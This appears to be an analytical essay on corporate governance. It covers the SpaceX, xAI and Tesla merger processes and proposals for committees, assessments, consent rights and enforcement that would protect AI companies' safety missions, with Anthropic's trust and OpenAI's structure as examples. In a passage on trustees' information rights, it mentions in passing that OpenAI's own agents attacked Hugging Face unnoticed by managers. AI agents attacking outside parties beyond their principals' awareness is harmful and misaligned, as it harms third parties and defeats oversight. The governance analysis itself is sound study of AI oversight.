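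SpaceX argues that a single forum will apply Texas law more consistently. That is a fair argument, and Delaware's judges had also worried about companies paying to settle weak suits. But the bylaws hinder strong suits as well as weak ones, and SpaceX warned investors that arbitration could sometimes cost them more than they stood to recover. Texas law also presumes that directors acted in good faith. Musk holds about 84% of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot replace the board.

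### Two committees and a refusal

Tesla and SpaceX both had public shareholders when they began to discuss a merger, and the procedure looked quite different:

| | SpaceX and xAI, February 2026 | SpaceX and Tesla, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who negotiated | Not disclosed in the sections on insiders and the board | A special committee on each side |
| Banks | No fairness opinion, by one account | Three banks advising the committees |
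| Shareholders' role | Companies did not consult all investors | More than half of Tesla's shares needed in favour |
| Result | Completed | Abandoned |

Musk confirmed the committees on October 20, 2026. Chittum (2026) reported in *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk* that Musk called himself a "conflicted party" and compared the process to an "odd kabuki dance" in which two groups were talking and he could not join in.

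The members became known a month later. 凤凰网's *特斯拉与SpaceX合并新进展，五名谈判董事曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, lists SpaceX's members as Roelof Botha, a former head of the investment firm Sequoia, and the venture capitalist Randy Glein. Tesla's were its chair, Robyn Denholm, and the directors Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung. The companies had found that none had a direct financial conflict, but all five had long-standing ties to Musk.

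Some of those ties are on record. Denholm and Wilson-Thompson had run the committee that spent seven months on Musk's 2025 pay plan, which could be worth up to about $1 trillion. Tesla (2025) then told shareholders that the fundamental question in the vote was whether they wanted to keep him as chief executive. Glein had joined SpaceX's board only in February 2026, but he had attended its meetings as an observer since 2009. Under Delaware's tests, a history like this would not automatically disqualify a director. In Texas, either company could have asked a judge to confirm in advance that its committee was independent. A challenger would then have needed new facts to dispute that finding.

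SpaceX hired Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, and Tesla hired Evercore. SpaceX's two banks were the first named on the cover of its offering document, so they had recently earned fees from the company and could hope for more. Evercore was not among the 23 banks on that cover, so it looks more independent of SpaceX. Tesla's shareholders also needed independent advice more than SpaceX's did.

They needed it because Musk owned about 20% of Tesla but roughly 40% to 48% of SpaceX, depending on whether one counts his options and the shares he has yet to earn. If the exchange of shares undervalued Tesla by $100 billion, he would therefore gain $20 billion to $28 billion. He may also have wanted size for its own sake. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, in their *Letter to SpaceX*, wrote on behalf of large public pension funds about reports of a new pay award for Musk. It depends partly on SpaceX reaching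 a value of $7.5 trillion. A merged company worth $3.4 trillion would have been almost halfway there, unless the award adjusts for acquisitions. (The award also requires a colony of a million people on Mars.)

Musk said the merger would need a majority of Tesla's outstanding shares, which he called "quite a high hurdle". He did not mention excluding his own votes. Texas law can require a vote that excludes an insider's shares, but only during the three years after the insider becomes a large shareholder, so it would probably not have covered Musk.

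It is tempting to conclude that Tesla's shareholders would have had a weaker vote than minority approval, but that depends on how many of them took part. Of every 100 Tesla shares, Musk held 20 and others held 80. With his 20, the merger needed just over 30 more:

| Proportion of the others' shares voted | Support needed among those votes, with Musk's shares counted | Support needed if only the others' votes cast counted |
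|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 62.5% | 50% |

If a quarter of the other shares were not voted, the two rules would be equally strict, and with lower turnout Musk's version would be stricter. Its weakness is that it would have been easiest to pass when most shareholders voted. At SpaceX, Musk had about 85% of the votes, so he alone would have decided any vote that included his shares.

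The arguments for the merger were about efficiency. Luke Rahbari, a fund manager, told Chittum that the companies already shared technology and data, and that combining them could cut duplicated research spending. Nejat Seyhun, a finance professor, expected Tesla's shareholders to resist a deal at the market price but accept one at a premium of 20% or more. Teslarati quoted another fund manager, Gary Black, who estimated that a purchase by SpaceX could dilute Tesla's shareholders by 28%. He said the institutional investors he knew hated the idea because they preferred companies in a single business.

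On December 3 Denholm told Tesla's annual meeting that the two sides were still working through questions about the deal, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). The companies ended the talks four days later. ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026) quotes filings in which Tesla cited disagreement over terms including valuation, and SpaceX said the companies had been "unable to reach agreement on price and other terms". Both committees dissolved themselves or were dissolved by their boards, and Tesla ended its advisers' contracts.

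Five directors with long ties to Musk ended a merger that he had told investors had "a lot of merit". Special committees exist to make such refusals possible, but refusals are rare in deals this large. Neither Southern Peru's committee nor Lynch's managed to refuse. But nobody outside the companies knows how much Musk wanted the deal by December, so the refusal may not have taken much courage. It is also not public which committee was holding out.

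Tesla's shares were down 8.7% early that morning, according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026), while SpaceX's rose about 2% before the market opened. By the afternoon Tesla's shares were down nearly 12%, according to Stumpf's *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All*. Investors had apparently expected terms that favoured Tesla's shareholders, which suggests that SpaceX's committee may have objected to the price. Stumpf also reports that analysts thought Tesla's high valuation contributed to the end of the talks. If that is right, the process protected SpaceX's minority shareholders from overpaying, although Musk also stood to gain from a low price for Tesla.

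### Who looked after safety

xAI once had a legal commitment to more than its shareholders, because it began as a public benefit corporation (PBC). MediaPost reported that it had dropped the status by May 2024, ten months before it bought X. Like the imaginary company whose shareholders all voted to delete its safety rule, xAI would not normally have needed a special committee or a banker to make that change.

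If xAI had kept its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC), its sale to SpaceX would probably not have gone much differently. Its directors would have had to weigh the public benefit, but Musk controlled the company, and judges give PBC directors wide latitude. The loss matters more for what could have come later, because xAI had already given up its public purpose and investors in SpaceX, an ordinary Texas company, never had to decide whether to keep it.

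No published account of the two mergers or the Tesla talks, which had the most safeguards, shows that anyone was assigned to judge the effect on AI safety. EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026) describes Tesla's committee as reviewing closer ties with SpaceX, including a merger, and SpaceX's committee as assessing a combination. The merged company would have owned Grok, self-driving cars, humanoid robots and a satellite network. A committee bargaining over price had reason to consider the dangers of combining these only if those dangers might lead to lawsuits, fines or lost sales.

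Such costs mean that a price can reflect some safety problems. By the time SpaceX bought xAI, regulators were examining xAI because Grok had spread sexualised images. A former employee named Kim has since sued, alleging that xAI dismissed him in September 2025 just before he was to present safety recommendations to its executives, according to ValueTheMarkets' *Whistleblower Lawsuit Against xAI and SpaceX Could Impact Largest IPO in History*. A careful buyer would have investigated these unproven allegations and perhaps paid less, but a lower price would not have made Grok safer.

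In the companies' defence, the law did not require more. Special committees exist to protect shareholders, and five investors and executives are not obviously the right people to judge AI risk. SpaceX could also reasonably argue that its managers and regulators should handle safety year-round, not only during a merger. But its offering document provided for two standing board committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations, and the main duties it listed for them did not include AI safety. Neither resembles the OpenAI committee that can halt a model's release.

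Conflicts of interest remained after the talks ended. Tesla and SpaceX still have joint projects, including Macrohard and Terafab, whose financial terms and intellectual property rights were unsettled when SpaceX went public. xAI also bought about $1 billion of goods and services from Tesla between 2024 and April 2026. SpaceX's audit committee now reviews such deals with insiders, except some that its policy approves in advance. The committee's first two members were Glein and Jurvetson.

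## How the safeguards could be adapted to protect a safety mission

The directors who ended the Tesla and SpaceX talks had advisers who could estimate whether a price was bad for shareholders. To protect a safety mission in a similar way, a company would have to change whom the committee serves, what the adviser assesses and who votes.

Here is a hypothetical deal to test these changes on. An AI company is a public benefit corporation (PBC) whose nonprofit parent can halt its releases. Its chief executive owns a third of a data-centre business, which offers to sell the company $20 billion of computing capacity at the market price, with payment spread over ten years. The contract's one unusual term makes everything the company still owes due at once if it goes nine months without releasing a better model.

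An ordinary special committee would find the price fair. It might also accept the unusual term, because the company already releases a model every four months. The nonprofit would keep its right to halt releases, but a long halt could cost the company $20 billion.

### A committee that serves only the mission

The members of a mission committee would sit on the board of the nonprofit or trust that guards the mission, rather than the company's board. A PBC's directors normally have to balance safety against profit, so a director who always put safety first would be neglecting part of the job. Delaware boards can delegate their powers only to their own directors, so a committee of outsiders needs powers under the company's charter or a contract, as OpenAI's safety committee has.

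Committee members would own no shares in the company. Shares encourage members of an ordinary committee to hold out for a better price, but here they would give a member a reason to approve a deal despite safety concerns. If refusing the data-centre deal cut the share price by 5%, a member with $10 million of stock would lose $500,000. Members would also choose their own advisers, who should include engineers as well as lawyers. The company would promise in its charter not to sign a deal without the committee's approval.

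At OpenAI, only Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano could qualify for the committee. Delaware's safe harbours accept a committee of two, but one resignation could then remove half its expertise.

Besides deals with insiders, the committee would need a say over any large contract that makes delay expensive, before the company signs it. By the time OpenAI's nonprofit decided on the 2025 recapitalization, the company had already signed funding contracts that made refusal expensive. In the invented deal, the committee could accept the computers and refuse the nine-month term.

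A contract lets Google tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic could miss a target by holding back a model, and a rule that covered only insiders' deals might not apply to this contract.

The evidence for the power to refuse is good, but nearly all of it, such as the *Lynch* case and the Israeli pay reform, concerns money. There is little evidence about safety missions beyond Kolter's testimony about two delays at OpenAI. The rules that members should own no shares and serve only the mission are supported by argument rather than evidence.

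### An assessment of who can still stop a release

An assessor who had to declare a deal "safe" would have even more freedom than a banker who declares a price fair, because experts disagree widely about the chance of an accident.

The assessor could answer a narrower question: how does the deal change the power to delay or stop a release? For the invented deal, the answer might look like this:

| | Before the deal | After the deal |
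|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a release | The nonprofit's committee | The nonprofit's committee |
| Who can change that rule | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board |
| Cost of a three-month halt | $1 billion in late sales | $1 billion in late sales |
| Cost of a ten-month halt | $4 billion in late sales | $4 billion in late sales, plus up to $20 billion due at once |

Two assessors who disagree about how dangerous AI is should still fill in much the same table, because most of the entries come from contracts and charters. The method would miss a deal that raises the danger without changing the controls, as a merger of SpaceX and Tesla might have done. An assessor could describe the risks of such a deal, but there is no agreed scale for scoring them.

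The research on bankers suggests that the mission committee should hire the assessor, who should report before the parties agree on terms. It also suggests that the company should publish the assessment and disclose both the assessor's past work for either side and whether the assessor independently checked the company's information.

A fee that does not depend on closing also seems sensible, but the studies of bankers' fees give this rule the least support.

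In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Illinois will go further and require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

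Auditors who already knew a company's safety procedures could fill in much of the "before" column within days. That speed would help, because the Tesla and SpaceX talks ended only seven weeks after Elon Musk confirmed that committees were negotiating. But an audit of whether a company follows its procedures does not show who would control those procedures after a merger. A yearly audit could also be eleven months old when a deal is proposed.

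An auditor that a company chooses would have the same reason to please the company's managers that a bank has when it writes a fairness opinion. Under the accord, companies are also due to hire auditors a month before the government's deadline for minimum standards on internal controls.

Both schemes would be more useful if the mission committee could order an extra assessment of any major deal and have the company pay for it. California's attorney general already has a similar right to hire experts if OpenAI's Foundation proposes giving up control.

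### Consent, and the weaker right to notice

The mission's equivalent of minority approval is a consent right, under which the company cannot take certain steps unless a mission representative agrees. These steps might include merging, changing the mission or its safety rules, issuing new voting shares, and transferring a powerful model to someone else. OpenAI's Foundation has consent rights over several of these.

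A consent right applies whether or not an insider has a conflict of interest, so it would work even if every shareholder voted to delete a company's safety rule.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has mostly indirect power, although it looks like a holder of consent rights and some accounts treat it as one. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, for example, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions.

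Apart from choosing directors, the Trust mainly has a right to advance notice. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the charter as it stood before the public offering, Anthropic must notify the Trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changes hands. The Trust must consent to converting its own special share into ordinary stock, but it cannot similarly veto a sale of the company.

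To stop a sale, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected, whose legal duty is to balance safety with profit. If the directors disagreed, the trustees could replace them and hope the new ones acted in time. A consent right would let the trustees block the sale themselves with a single decision.

Several groups share power over Anthropic:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
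| Electing four of the seven directors | The Trust |
| Electing the other three, and most shareholder votes | The seven founders, whose single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes |
| Strategy and daily management | The board and managers |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the offering documents expressly deny the trustees authority over strategy or daily management. The documents are less clear about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a director of an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

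Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust appears to have chosen both, so this is the nearest thing Anthropic has to a mission committee. But as company directors, they still have the usual duty to balance the mission against other interests.

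The Trust's directors have also gone at least four months without a majority. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors chosen by the Trust, resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties unless he has a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat.

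### Trustees who are captured or badly informed

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search, Anthropic said at the time. The trustees now elect their own successors for one-year terms. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), an account by lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust. Frazier called choosing five people to make such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

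The structure does remove some of the usual pressures. Unlike directors of an ordinary controlled company, trustees have no financial stake and do not depend on the chief executive to keep their seats.

However, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains from the original five. The others serving in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs (Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A fifth seat was empty, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic had announced in January, was no longer a member.

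The trustees are distinguished, and it is hard to imagine a company bullying Bernanke. But none has made a career in AI safety, which Anthropic lists first among the expertise trustees should have. The founding trustees included one AI safety specialist, Christiano. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

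Trustees can make up for some of this with advisers and information. They have a much broader right to information than ordinary shareholders, and may ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential data or avoid costs that clearly exceed the benefit. But the right helps only trustees who know what to ask for, and even OpenAI's managers missed their own agents' attack on Hugging Face. Permanent technical staff who report to the trustees and can look for themselves without having to request information would help more than another eminent trustee, though nobody has tested this either.

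### Amendment by the people it restrains

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. Under a "failsafe", a large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

The Ben & Jerry's dispute suggests there is good reason for a failsafe. Trustees who lost their judgment could seriously harm a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and Anthropic itself called the Trust an experiment. The majority needed to use the failsafe was also meant to rise as the Trust gained power.

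The founders' new share changes the sums, though, if it counts towards that majority. With 50.1% of the votes, they need the following support from everyone else:

| Majority needed | Share of the other votes the founders need |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% |

The founders could meet even a 75% requirement with half of the other votes. Mowshowitz reads the offering documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees get a special class of shares that carries votes only on certain matters.

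The founders created the Trust and have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so they may well be its best defenders. But they also run the company the Trust is supposed to restrain, and each has about 240 million shares, roughly 1.4% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the offering, each founder's stake would be worth about $21 billion, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $1 billion, or about $200 million counting only the shares they will keep after the pledge.

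A company could adapt minority approval by excluding its managers' votes from any decision to weaken the mission body. The evidence for excluding insiders is among the best in this field, though it comes from pay and related-party deals. A one-year waiting period before an amendment takes effect would also give regulators and the press time to react, but this proposal is supported only by argument.

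Both depend on outsiders knowing the rules. In early October, loops found that neither the Trust's agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and could only presume that those documents explained how to dissolve the Trust. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews content decisions on Meta's social networks, has published the agreement behind its own Delaware trust, including the clause on amendments, so publication is possible.

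The Trust's share has no expiry date, whereas the founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining in their jointly owned company. The Trust should therefore become stronger over time. But if the most dangerous decisions come in the next few years, the founders will still hold most of the votes.

### Lost money and lost time

Supporters of mission safeguards can cite Anthropic's fundraising as evidence that investors will accept them. Anthropic raised $141 billion with the Trust in place and had $131 billion left when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz. Public investors then bought shares after reading that they generally could not affect any vote.

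Investors have been willing to fund a company with a mission guardian, but they may have accepted the Trust because they expected it never to cost them money. The Trust's best-known actions have been appointments, such as Narasimhan's in April 2026. Investors might be much less willing to fund a company whose guardian had halted two profitable models.

Refusals would also hurt some companies more than others. Anthropic could probably survive losing Google's $30 billion, but it needs its revenue to keep growing because it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. A mission committee should therefore review such contracts when the company signs them.

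The harder objection is that rivals would carry on. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's documents to mean that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. One company's caution therefore does little to delay those capabilities, but it can still prevent the company's own mistakes, such as releasing a model it could not control or selling one to a careless buyer. A consent right would cover these decisions.

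Delay during a deal is easier to manage, with a deadline. The company and the mission representative would have to agree on what it means if the representative doesn't answer in time. Treating silence as consent could let an overworked trustee approve a sale by accident, while treating it as refusal could let a committee block a deal without giving a reason. It would be simplest to start the response period only when the representative has all the material facts, as California's agreement with OpenAI does, and to treat silence as a refusal that the company can ask a judge to review.

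### Someone who can sue

A consent right protects the mission only if someone can enforce it. Purpose trusts pursue an aim instead of benefiting named people, and Delaware law lets the trust agreement specify who may sue to enforce it. Anthropic's agreement names the company and groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. These parties have the most reason to complain that the trustees are too cautious, and few of them would sue because the trustees were too lax.

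The agreement could also name someone outside the company to enforce it, such as a former trustee, a university or another nonprofit. The enforcer would need to see the same documents as the trustees and would need money for lawyers, which the company could set aside in advance. Company lawyers would object, fairly, that the enforcer could use lawsuits to pursue a private agenda. The agreement could reduce this risk by letting the enforcer ask a judge to order or forbid specific acts but not to award damages, which would leave little to gain from a weak suit.

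The wording of the right also affects how readily courts can enforce it. Judges avoid deciding whether directors weighed safety properly, but they routinely decide whether a company got a committee's written approval before signing an agreement. Delaware's courts have often punished boards for failing to follow proper procedure.

If a company's charter requires the approval, shareholders can also sue over a breach of that requirement even when the deal falls within one of Delaware's safe harbours.

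The mission body could then usually sue for itself, since the right would be its own. Anthropic's Trust would struggle to sue over the duty to balance, because its single share, which has no financial value, falls far short of the stake the law requires. It would not face that obstacle if Anthropic ignored a veto written into the Trust's own share. A mission body might still choose not to act. OpenAI's agreement with California addresses that risk by giving the attorney general rights of his own. No public official has such rights over Anthropic's Trust.
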